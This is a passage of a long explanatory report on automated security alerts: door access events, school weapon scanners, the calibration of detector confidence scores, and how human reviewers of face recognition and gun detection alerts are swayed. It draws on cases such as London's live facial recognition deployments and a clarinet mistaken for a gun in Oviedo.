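Distance can also reveal a shared card. If one card opens two doors 400 metres apart within 60 seconds, the holder would have had to run at almost 7 metres a second. Two people probably have copies of the card, unless one door's clock is wrong. If a single borrowed card is used only once a day, the photograph may be the only clue.

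NPSA says that access control alone can't keep out an unauthorised person who is working with an authorised one, but it gives no figure for how often people tailgate.

### How many door alerts are false

Official documents set limits for false alerts and explain why they matter, but the available figures for false "forced" alerts come from companies that sell products to reduce them.

WBDG's *Intrusion Detection* (2018), model contract text for US government buildings, allows an average of one false alarm per sensor zone every 30 days. It also allows one nuisance alarm per zone every seven days during the first 60 days. If a site has 200 doors and each is a zone, a new system could meet these limits and still interrupt the reviewer with about seven false and 29 nuisance alarms a day.

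The U.S. Department of Energy's *Analysis and Evaluation of the Operability and Reliability of the Intrusion Detection* (2016) warns that false and nuisance alarms affect operators' confidence in a system. Too many planned tests can also make operators complacent. *The impact of false and nuisance alarms on the design optimization*, by Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, describes a model in which even low rates of these alarms could slow operators' responses, partly because alarms form a queue. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how many alarms real doors produce.

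In *AI-powered video analysis for Door Forced Open scenarios*, a supplier says, based on conversations with customers, that over 90% of "door forced" alarms are false, and gives cleaners working on the door as one cause. The same supplier claims in *What's New in Ambient Access Intelligence* that large companies can have millions of forced and held events a year.

Another security software company, HiveWatch, found a false alarm rate of nearly 44% at large organisations, according to CIO Influence's *HiveWatch Report Finds Only 19% of Security Teams Consistently Meet Their Own*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says HiveWatch surveyed 300 people responsible for security at US organisations. The 44% covers alarms in general, so it doesn't contradict the higher figure for forced doors. A buyer can't use either figure to predict the false alarm rate at a particular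 building. A few weeks of that building's alerts, with a cause recorded for each, would be better evidence.

### Weapon screening at school entrances

An alert from a weapon scanner at an entrance needs less supporting evidence, because the person and the object are both there and a member of staff can look in the bag. The same employee usually reviews the alert and responds to it.

Baltimore City uses Evolv scanners to screen students as they walk in. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools has city* reports on a city council committee hearing that followed the Kenwood alert of October 2025. That alert came from Omnilert's camera software in neighbouring Baltimore County, not from an Evolv scanner.

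School officials told the committee that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning in 27 high schools and that about 30% trigger alerts. Harmless items such as laptops, cans and drink containers cause nearly all of these alerts. WCBM, a local radio station, attributes the same figures to a pilot programme, so the current rate may differ.

At 30%, staff would have about 4,200 alerts to check every morning, or 156 per school. WCBM reports 53 scanning systems, or about 79 alerts each. If students arrive over 45 minutes and each search takes 30 seconds, one employee at each system would spend almost 40 of those minutes searching. Longer searches would create a queue or require more staff.

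Very few of these searches find a weapon. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* reports that an earlier pilot at six schools produced about 17,500 alerts from over 73,000 scans and found ten weapons. The article gives the share of alerts that found a weapon as 1%, but ten out of 17,500 is about 0.06%. CBS News reports that the scanners found no weapons in the school year before the hearing and one BB gun in the current year.

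The schools' chief of staff said the system seemed to be a deterrent. It may be, but scanners that missed weapons would produce the same result. The committee's chair pointed out that the US Federal Trade Commission had alleged that Evolv's scanners "failed in several instances to detect weapons in schools". Staff could test the scanners by carrying replica weapons through them, much as police test face recognition with their own employees.

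Evolv's figures make the zero harder to interpret. Its *Building Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide* claims over 3,000 knives found in schools and 173 million education visitors screened in the first half of 2026, roughly one knife per 58,000 people. At that rate, Baltimore would find a knife about every four school days. Its students may carry fewer knives, or the searches may miss them. The count may also exclude knives, since WCBM's report says only that the scanners found no guns in the earlier year.

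A search can miss a weapon even after a correct alert. An employee who finds a laptop may assume it explains the alert, stop looking and miss a knife underneath. Evolv says a tablet directs staff to the person who triggered the alert. Staff should then check that the laptop was where the scanner flagged, take it out and scan the bag again. With 79 alerts per system, rescanning after each one would lengthen the queue, so schools might do better to have students take out laptops before the first scan.

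Even a perfect scanner checks only the people who walk through it. Education Week (2026) describes two shootings at the same Dallas school. In April 2024, a student passed through the metal detectors and shot a classmate later that day. School police blamed "human error". A year later, one student opened a locked side door for another, who then wounded four people in a shooting. If that door had an exit sensor, its controller would probably have logged a normal exit and raised no alert.

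## What a confidence score means

A door controller normally reports an event without a score. Camera software typically includes a score between 0 and 1. A guard who reads "gun, 0.90" could easily take it to mean a 90% chance of a gun. In a school, the real chance might be 4% or less, even if 0.90 was accurate when the supplier tested the software.

### Where the number comes from

An object detector picks out candidate objects in the picture and calculates a raw number, the logit, for each label it can assign. A logit can be any positive or negative number, so the software converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A common formula is

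score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.50, and a logit of 2.2 gives 0.90. During training, the developers adjust the network until pictures labelled "gun" get high logits and other pictures get low ones. The formula does not measure how many objects with a logit of 2.2 are really guns.

Training can also push the scores too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network labels almost all its training pictures correctly, it can still improve its training result by raising the scores of those correct answers. The network makes more mistakes on new pictures, but its scores stay high.

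Some newer detectors let the user type what to look for, and the score depends on how closely part of the picture matches the text. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested three of these on photographs of everyday things. In one detector, small objects scored 0.18 on average and large ones 0.52. Scores also depended on the wording. Large objects averaged 0.40 when the researchers searched for them by name, such as "a dog", and 0.19 when they searched for "an object". A pistol at the far end of a corridor may therefore score much lower than the same pistol near the camera.

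A face matcher, by contrast, turns each face into a long list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are, often with a measure called cosine similarity. For two very short lists, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The 0.96 doesn't mean there is a 96% chance that the two pictures show the same person, because the calculation doesn't include how many strangers would score just as high.

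To turn a similarity score into a probability, someone has to collect pairs of pictures known to show the same person or different people, and work out how often pairs with each score were true matches. *FairCal* (2021) describes this conversion for face matchers. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) makes a similar point about forensic comparisons, where a higher score is stronger evidence than a lower one but neither number has a meaning of its own until someone converts it.

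London's minimum of 0.64 therefore doesn't mean that an alert has a 64% chance of being right. At Wood Green, 91% of the alerts were correct. With a different crowd or watchlist, that percentage could be much lower at the same minimum.

### Measuring calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores agree with how often it is right, so that about 90% of the findings scored 0.9 are correct. In symbols, for every score p,

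P(correct | score = p) = p.

To test this, the tester needs findings for which the right answer is known, and sorts them into groups, or bins, by score. Suppose a test of a gun detector produces 200 findings (the numbers are invented):

| Score range | Findings | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
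| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of findings that are correct against the average score. If the detector is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here all five points lie below it, so the detector is overconfident, meaning that its scores are higher than the share of findings it gets right.

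*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) shows error bars on such a diagram because a bin with few findings may be off the diagonal by chance. The 0.7–0.8 bin has only 20 findings and a standard error of about 0.11, so its gap of 0.15 could well be due to chance. The top bin has a standard error of about 0.05, so its gap of 0.10 is harder to dismiss.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of findings in each bin:

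ECE = sum over bins of (findings in bin / all findings) × |share correct − average score|.

For the table, this is (4 + 6 + 3 + 6 + 6) / 200 = 0.125. On average, the scores are 12.5 percentage points away from the share correct.

A low ECE can be misleading for a detector, because many detectors produce large numbers of findings with scores near zero that never become alerts. Adding 1,800 wrong findings scored 0.01 to the table would cut the ECE to about 0.02, but the alerts that people see would be as overconfident as before. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues criticise the usual ways of measuring calibration in detectors. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), they object that the results depend on the score cut-off and neglect the objects that the detector missed. A buyer should ask for the ECE of findings above the alert threshold and the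 share of guns missed.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless for choosing between alerts. If 2% of alerts were correct and the detector scored every alert 0.02, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a reviewer decide which alert to open first.

### Temperature scaling and other corrections

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling to correct overconfident scores without retraining the network. The developer divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before converting it to a score. With T = 2, a logit of 2.2 becomes 1.1 and the score drops from 0.90 to 0.75. The developer chooses the T that makes the scores fit a set of labelled pictures that the network hasn't trained on.

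In one test by Guo and colleagues, a network that sorted small pictures into 100 categories had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the scores using a single number, cut the error to 1.3%. But it doesn't change the order of the scores. If a clarinet scored higher than a rifle before the correction, it still does afterward, so the correction can't help the reviewer tell them apart.

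With the formula given earlier, temperature scaling also can't lower a score from above 0.5 to below it, because dividing a positive logit by T leaves it positive. Platt scaling, an older method, can do this because it adds a constant to the logit as well as multiplying it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) used two detectors' scores to estimate whether patches of a picture were empty. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.99 to 0.54, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.002. But the scores were about as bad as before on patches of sizes other than the one used to fit the correction.

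Isotonic regression replaces the scores with a series of rising steps that fit the labelled data. According to *Correctness Metric Matters*, Kuzucu and colleagues found that it beat a detector trained for good calibration by more than seven points on a detection version of ECE. But it is dangerous for rare events, because if the ten highest-scoring findings in the labelled set happen to be guns, it can give every later finding in that score range a probability of exactly 1. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested isotonic regression on 15 datasets, none from cameras, and found riskily high scores in 11, compared with six before any correction.

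### Changes in lighting, cameras and software

All these corrections depend on the system receiving pictures like those used to fit them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used in new settings, reports that calibration often fails there. Scores can become too high or too low, and the error can vary with the object's type, size and position in the picture.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on street scenes photographed on clear days, then tested them on another set of pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The ECE of one detector, DETR, rose from 0.44 in clear daylight to 0.58 at night. The ECE of another, Faster R-CNN, rose from 0.20 in clear daylight to 0.26 at night and 0.28 in rain.

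Three detectors from the YOLO family had an ECE below 0.03 in all conditions. The paper gives no minimum score for counting a detection, so large numbers of near-zero scores may partly explain this result. The detectors also missed many more people in the dark. The newest found 55% of people in clear daylight and 36% at night, while its ECE improved slightly. Missed people have no score, so the reviewer can't tell from the scores that the camera is much less useful after sunset.

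Recalibrating the scores doesn't solve that problem. In a test on foggy street scenes reported in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), isotonic regression improved calibration, but the fog still made the detector locate objects less accurately.

Changing the type of camera can also change the scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, studied infrared cameras that record the temperature at each point. The software found people slightly better with the true temperatures than with a greyscale imitation of them. But its scores were less well calibrated with the true temperatures, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.142, compared with about 0.05 when the researchers shuffled the temperatures between pictures. A site that switches to thermal cameras to improve detection at night would therefore need to check the scores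 again.

New software can make an old threshold unsuitable even if the cameras stay the same. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports the thresholds at which two detectors would each miss about 5% of fires and smoke. The threshold was 0.277 for the first detector and 0.420 for the second. A site that replaced the second with the first but kept the threshold at 0.420 would miss more fires than planned.

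The most direct remedy is to test the installed system with its own cameras and lighting. For guns, staff could carry replicas past the cameras when the building is empty. If about 90% of the findings in a score range are correct, measuring that share with a standard error of two percentage points takes around 225 findings, plus another 225 for the night cameras. But a staged test contains far more guns than a normal school day, so the measured share may not hold in normal use.

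### When the base rate changes

A score calibrated on test pictures can be badly wrong in a school because guns are rarer there. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a precision of 94.3% for a weapon detector on 2,191 test pictures. All but 444 of them, about four in five, contained a weapon.

Suppose instead that half the objects in a test are guns and that a score of 0.9 is calibrated for that test. Nine of every ten objects with that score are then guns, so the odds of a gun are 9 to 1. Because guns and other objects are equally common in the test, a gun is nine times as likely as another object to get this score.

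Now suppose that 1 candidate in 200 at a school is a gun. The odds before the score are 1 to 199. The score multiplies them by nine, which gives 9 to 199, or a probability of 9/208, about 4%.

In general, if t is the share of guns in the test and b is the share in use,

new odds = test odds × [b / (1 − b)] / [t / (1 − t)].

The table applies this to other scores and to the much lower base rate of two guns in 100,000 objects from the earlier example:

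| Score, calibrated on a half-gun test | Probability at 1 in 200 | Probability at 2 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| 0.9 | 4.3% | 0.02% |
| 0.99 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 83% | 2% |

When the target is rare, most of the useful differences between scores are at the very top of the scale. At a base rate of 1 in 200, an increase in the score from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the probability that a detection is real from 33% to 83%, but a screen that rounds to two decimal places would show these scores as 0.99 and 1.00. The 90% score alleged in the Kenwood High School case likewise means little without knowing how the supplier calibrated it and how rare guns are on those cameras.

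Developers can create the same mismatch during training if they discard most of the harmless pictures to give the network a more even mix. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) describes the extreme overprediction this causes.

The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that guns and other objects still get each score as often as they did in the test. This may not hold in a school. If the test used phones and wallets but students carry clarinets and umbrellas, harmless objects may score 0.9 more often. If they do so three times as often, that score multiplies the odds of a gun by three instead of nine, and the probability of a gun falls from 4.3% to 1.5%.

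*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) offers a partial check of the assumption that only the base rate differs between the test and the school. A change in the base rate alone doesn't affect how well a detector ranks guns above other objects, so if the detector ranks them worse at the school, something else has changed too. Passing this check doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

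The school also needs to know its own base rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a way to estimate it from unlabelled data. That could work for common events, but guns are probably too rare. If the true rate is 2 in 100,000, an estimate that is 0.1 percentage points too high is about 50 times the true rate.

### From a probability to an action

A 4% chance of a gun is too high to ignore, but it means that 96 in 100 such alerts are wrong. Whether it justifies an action depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. Let C_false be the cost of acting when there is no gun, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there is one. If the probability of a gun is p, acting has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not acting has an average cost of p × C_miss. Acting is better when

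p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Each action can lead to different losses, so each has its own threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless look at a camera counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a needless armed response, which risks an innocent student being shot, counts as 1,000. If the gun is real, failing to respond at all counts as 20,000, and making police wait ten seconds for a reviewer to look counts as 4,000.

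| Action | C_false | C_miss | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the camera | 1 | 20,000 | 0.005% |
| Send armed police before anyone has looked | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

At 4.3%, somebody should look at the camera, but nobody should send armed police yet.

Because a school shooting is so much worse than a mistaken armed response, a 4% probability comes close to justifying sending police when nobody is available to check the alert. The choice is then between sending police and doing nothing, so C_miss is 20,000 and the threshold drops to 4.8%. The threshold is higher when a reviewer can answer within seconds, because waiting for them is far less harmful than doing nothing.

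The reviewer's answer then changes the probability. The reviewer in the earlier example confirmed 90% of real guns and 2% of false alerts, so a confirmation multiplies the odds of a real gun by 45. The odds rise from 9:199 to 405:199, a probability of 67%, and the police should go. If the reviewer sees no gun, the probability drops to about 0.5%, which is too low to send police but high enough to justify watching the next few seconds of video. The calculation assumes that objects that fool the software are no more likely than others to fool the reviewer. If they are more likely to, a confirmation is weaker evidence.

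Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but the rule shows what a policy implies about their relative size. A school that sends armed police to every alert when 2% are real is acting as if failing to send them to a real threat were at least 49 times as bad as a needless armed response. Parents and police could reasonably disagree about that figure, and the students who would face the guns should have a say in it. A supplier that sets the threshold in advance makes part of this choice for the school, parents, police and students.

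### What to send instead of a raw score

The simplest option is to leave the score out, as the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid did with the face alerts it sent to shop staff. This avoids confusion with a probability, but it also takes away the little help that the score gave. Three replacements could tell the reviewer more:

| Information | Example | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Local precision | "3 of the last 200 such alerts here were real" | The outcome of each of those alerts, with its camera, score and software version |
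| Verbal band | "Probably not a gun: look before acting" | A calibrated probability, the local base rate and agreed limits for each band |
| "Unable to judge" flag | "Too dark to tell" | A measure of picture quality, and labelled poor pictures to show when errors become too common |

Local precision is the easiest to understand, and it already reflects the local base rate, lighting and objects, but it is imprecise when the counts are small. If 3 of 200 alerts were real, the observed share is 1.5%, but the long-run share could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.3%. Even if none of the 200 had been real, the long-run share could still be about 1.5%.

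The word "such" also needs a definition. The hypothetical school system with 102 alerts a week would collect 200 in two weeks, but a school with one alert per school day would need 40 weeks. Separating high scores from low ones would take even longer, and a major software update makes the old count unreliable. Schools with the same software and similar cameras could combine their results, but the figure would then be less specific to each school.

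A verbal band is quicker to read than a number, but it can make a misleading score seem reasonable. If the software labels every raw score above 0.9 "high confidence", it will give that label to objects with a 4% chance of being guns. It would be better to base the limits on the cost rule, so that each band corresponds to an action. With the costs above, objects with a 0.005% to 20% chance of being guns would be marked "look before acting". Reviewers may also interpret "unlikely" differently, so their instructions should give the range in numbers.

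An "unable to judge" flag is useful when a picture is too poor for the software to give a sensible answer. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a study of software that moderates online content, uses two measures that would also work for cameras. Coverage is the share of cases that the software still decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. In the test with 200 findings, 71 were wrong, an error rate of 36%. If the software had flagged 50 dark pictures, and its findings on 35 of them were wrong, 150 findings would remain, 36 of them wrong. Coverage would be 75% and selective risk 24%. If the error rate had stayed at 36%, the flagged pictures would have been no harder to judge than the rest.

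The flagged pictures still have to go to a reviewer. The flag should also appear when a camera has raised no alert. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* points out that object detectors don't give a probability that an area is empty. Without the flag, a guard checking a dark corridor on the screen could take the lack of alerts to mean that nobody there has a gun.

A new installation has no local outcomes to count, so its alerts could carry the note "no local results yet", and the reviewer would have to rely on the picture. Once there are outcomes, the sample record for Hillside High School could show "3 of the last 200 alerts scored between 0.80 and 0.90 here were real" instead of the score of 0.83.

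## How reviewers judge alerts, and what sways them

A good reviewer can turn a stream of mostly false alerts into one that is worth acting on. In the hypothetical school system where the detector examines 100,000 objects a week, about 102 alerts reach the reviewer and 1.9 of them are guns. The table shows what the responder receives from two different reviewers:

| Review | Real alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Precision |
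|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 100 | 2% |
| Passes 95% of real and 2% of false alerts | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |
| Passes 95% of real and 20% of false alerts | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |

The second reviewer might have equally good eyesight and training but trust the detector more. When a picture is unclear, this reviewer assumes the software is right and passes the alert on.

A confirmation from the first reviewer multiplies the odds of a real gun by 47.5 (95/2), while one from the second multiplies them by only 4.75. If a reviewer passes everything, the multiplier is 1, so the review delays the alert without adding information. Review is therefore valuable only if the reviewer's judgement is at least partly independent of the detector's. Otherwise, the responder may treat the confirmation as new evidence when it only repeats the detector's judgement.

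### Face matching with an answer attached

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much being given an answer sways people. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of similar faces on paper and asked whether each pair showed the same person. They excluded 33 volunteers who failed a simple check with celebrity faces.

One group saw only the pairs of faces. The other two groups also saw a label on each pair, either "same person" or "different people". One of these groups believed the labels came from a computer, and the other believed they came from a human. Within each of these two groups, half the volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and the other half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels were right only half the time.

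The volunteers still followed them to some extent:

| Label | Same person, judged the same | Different people, judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

One possible explanation is that the labels distracted people from the faces. To test this, Howard and colleagues separated the ability to tell faces apart from the willingness to answer "same". Let H be the share of true matches that people accept and F the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Then

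sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The volunteers probably saw the faces about as well with labels as without, but needed less similarity to call two faces a match when the label was "same person". Their sensitivity, which is how well they could tell matching faces from different ones, was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people". The margins of error overlapped, so there was no clear sign of the drop that distraction would cause. The criterion, which is how similar two faces must look before someone calls them the same, fell from 0.27 with "different people" to 0.05 with "same person". In the middle of the seven-point answer scale, the label could move an answer by a full step, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched.

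A label from a human had the same effect as one from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone. This matters for any system that shows a second reviewer the first one's decision.

These were untrained people comparing deliberately difficult pairs, so the percentages don't transfer to a police control room. But even without any label, the participants accepted 19% of the false matches, close to the 20% assumed for the over-trusting reviewer above. This suggests that a reviewer can do that badly unaided on difficult pictures.

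Face recognition software influences reviewers more when a picture shows less of the face. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, where the people in the photographs wore face masks. The software may also be less reliable on such pictures.

Telling people to ignore an automated answer doesn't stop it from swaying them. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) used labels that were right on 60% of face pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that their participants followed the labels even when told to disregard them.

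Professional experience may not help reviewers much. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software searches a large database for faces similar to the applicant's, and the user decides whether any of them is the same person. Participants made errors on more than half the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by about 20 percentage points.

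Choosing from a list is harder than checking a single match. Still, an employer who says "trained staff" review every alert should be able to show how well those staff do on a test with known answers.

### What repeated false alarms do

Labels pull reviewers towards the machine's answer. A long run of false alerts pushes them the other way.

In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, alarms went off while people worked on another task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Other experiments from the period found that people also respond more slowly when most alarms are false. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect.

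If a reviewer did the same when only 2% of alerts were true, they would check two in every 100 properly and would almost certainly miss a real gun. That extrapolates far beyond the percentages in the experiment, and a person whose only job is to review alerts has less reason to skip them. A school secretary who receives alerts between phone calls is more like the people in the experiment.

Gérard and Manzey found in 2010 that participants were less likely to start ignoring alarms after many false ones if they could check the underlying data, although checking takes time away from other work. This also supports attaching a clip to every alert, because a reviewer who can dismiss a false alarm, such as a clarinet, in three seconds has less need to ignore alerts.

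Another remedy is to grade alarms by how likely they are to be true. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this on people who did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal". A simulated monitor showed them how likely a signal was. The graded alarms could improve performance on both tasks and didn't necessarily demand more attention.

*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) compared graded alarms with plain ones. Bustamante and Bliss concluded that people may respond less often overall with graded alarms but are more likely to respond to the true ones. The benefit was clearest when participants had a lot to do.

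Responding less often overall is a concern when the event is a shooting. Suppose the software marks 12 of the week's 102 alerts "probable" and the other 90 "possible", and the probable alerts include 1.5 of the week's 1.9 guns. A reviewer who starts with the probable alerts reaches most of the guns after 12 pictures, but one who learns to ignore the rest misses about 21% of them. The grade should decide which alerts the reviewer opens first, and the rules should still require someone to open the others.

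### Whether to show the score

These experiments on alarms support showing reviewers some measure of how likely an alert is to be correct. A label of "gun" or "match" alone leaves out any doubt, so it amounts to a score of complete certainty.

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* compared showing people a face matcher's similarity score with showing them only its yes-or-no answer. Participants judged pairs of faces, and only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the yes-or-no answer leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. The software alone got every pair right, and no participant did as well, even with its help.

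But showing a confidence score does not guarantee better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to predict from census details whether someone had a high income. When participants could see the model's confidence, they relied on the model more in cases where its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers' explanation was that to correct the model's errors, people also need information it lacks.

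A school reviewer sometimes knows something relevant that the score doesn't reflect, such as that the band rehearses on Tuesdays, when the clip shows a student taking the object out of an instrument case. But the reviewer has to use that knowledge before being swayed by the score, which is the reason to withhold the score until they have made a first judgement. Howard and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for forensic work, in which the examiner decides without seeing the software's answer and a third party combines the two.

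The software can reconcile the two positions by using the score to put the alerts most likely to be real at the top of the queue, but hiding it until the reviewer has given a first answer. The reviewer looks at the picture and records "gun", "no gun" or "can't tell". The screen then shows the score, preferably converted to local precision, and the reviewer may change the answer. The system keeps both answers so that they can be compared later to see whether the score makes reviewers better or worse. A first answer of "gun" should go to the responder at once.

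Hiding the score leaves one problem, because the reviewer still knows from the alert that the detector has reported a gun. Airport X-ray systems deal with a related difficulty by inserting pictures of weapons into the images of real bags. A gun detection centre could likewise insert test pictures of guns among its alerts. With 20 of these a week, the reviewer in the example would see a gun in about 18% of alerts instead of 2%, and the centre would learn how often its reviewers miss guns. Including test pictures of harmless lookalikes would show how often reviewers mistake other objects for guns. The system must prevent reviewers from forwarding test alerts to the police.

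### Live facial recognition in London, 2019 and 2026

London has unusually good public figures on what happens after an alert. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Metropolitan Police's trials in 2018 and 2019, and their independent report of July 2019 gives the outcomes of 42 alerts.

Officers in the control room rejected 16 of the alerts and judged 26 credible. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 and found that eight had been matched correctly to the watchlist and 14 had not. Fussey and Murray saw a presumption in favour of stopping people, although officers were supposed to assess each match first.

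If all 16 rejected alerts were false, the officers let through 14 of the 30 known false alerts, or about 47%. If some of the rejected alerts were correct, the officers let through an even larger share of the false ones.

The alerts have since become far more accurate. South West Londoner calculates from deployment records that the share of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The Metropolitan Police recorded 2,878 alerts in 2026 up to 16 October and lists 17 of them (0.6%) as false. It counts about 50 more as true but "unconfirmed". Even if all of those were wrong, the share of false alerts would be only 2.3%.

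It is much less clear that the reviewers have improved. The force's last annual report, which covers September 2024 to September 2025, recorded 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). Four of the ten people were not stopped, so six were (Metropolitan Police, 2025, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*).

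| | Trials observed in 2018–19 | September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 42 | 2,077 |
| Known or presumed false | 30 | 10 |
| False alerts that led to a stop | 14 (47%) | 6 (60%) |

Ten cases are too few to show that reviewers have become worse. Today's false alerts may also be harder to spot, because better software makes fewer obvious mistakes. But nothing in the table suggests that human review made false alerts rarer. Better software seems to be the reason, perhaps along with stricter settings.

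Accuracy this high makes the human review hard to assess, because an officer in 2026 who stopped every flagged person without looking at the pictures would have been right more than 99% of the time. After hundreds of correct alerts, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, whereas a gun reviewer learns from experience to expect a false one.

A habit of trusting alerts would be a poor guide elsewhere. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments at London railway stations, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The system raised one alert, which was false. The rate of false alerts per face was very low, but anyone who trusted the alert would have been wrong.

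The Metropolitan Police say that trained officers review every alert before any action. The UK's data protection regulator found that the force was not refreshing the training and kept no official record of who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator still rated the force's use of the technology "reasonable" overall. Given what White and colleagues found about passport officers, recording who completed the training would be only a first step. A force that already sends its own staff past the cameras to test the software could also send lookalikes and count how many its officers wrongly stop.

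In London, officers limit the harm from false alerts mostly after the review, when they speak to the person. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* describes a pilot in Croydon with one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. Officers stopped the person, quickly saw the mistake and let them go. The conversation in the street was a second check, with evidence that the pictures didn't contain. Correcting an error this way is tolerable if the officers approach calmly. With a suspected gunman, police are likely to arrive with weapons drawn, so reviewers have to establish much more from the pictures beforehand.

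### The clarinet in Oviedo

In December 2025, human reviewers at ZeroEyes confirmed a gun alert triggered by a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school went into a "code red" lockdown and police searched the building.

Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the human layer "apparently failed", but what the reviewers saw makes this less certain. Ars Technica reported that police went in expecting a man in camouflage, with a suspected weapon pointed down a hallway and held like a shouldered rifle. He was a student in military costume for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. His pose and clothes fitted a gunman, and ZeroEyes' reviewers work from images, without a live feed that might have shown what he did next.

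But the images also contained signs of the mistake, which someone could see once they had time and a reason to doubt. When officers found no gunman, they checked with dispatchers, who said a closer look at the pictures suggested a band instrument.

ZeroEyes did not accept that it had made an error. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that the school didn't consider it an error either, and that sending police was better than not sending them. A spokesperson told Ars Technica that schools ask the company to forward an alert if there is any fraction of a doubt. The principal, Melissa Laudani, asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school.

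The company has a reasonable point about this picture. Dismissing a real rifle as a clarinet is a far worse mistake than the reverse, and few people would want to have to tell them apart in a few seconds. As a general rule, though, "any fraction of a doubt" defeats most of the purpose of the review. With the invented costs from the previous section, sending armed police before a ten-second look made sense only above a 20% chance of a gun. A reviewer who must forward every doubtful picture will behave like the one who passes 20% of false alerts, and the police will find a gun about one time in 12.

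The reviewers may have thought "probably a rifle, possibly not", but that doubt also didn't reach the police, who expected a gunman. ZeroEyes says that its reviewers can tell police when a weapon appears to be a BB gun, to calm the response. The reviewers could presumably also say that a long object might be an instrument and suggest that someone at the school check the corridor camera.

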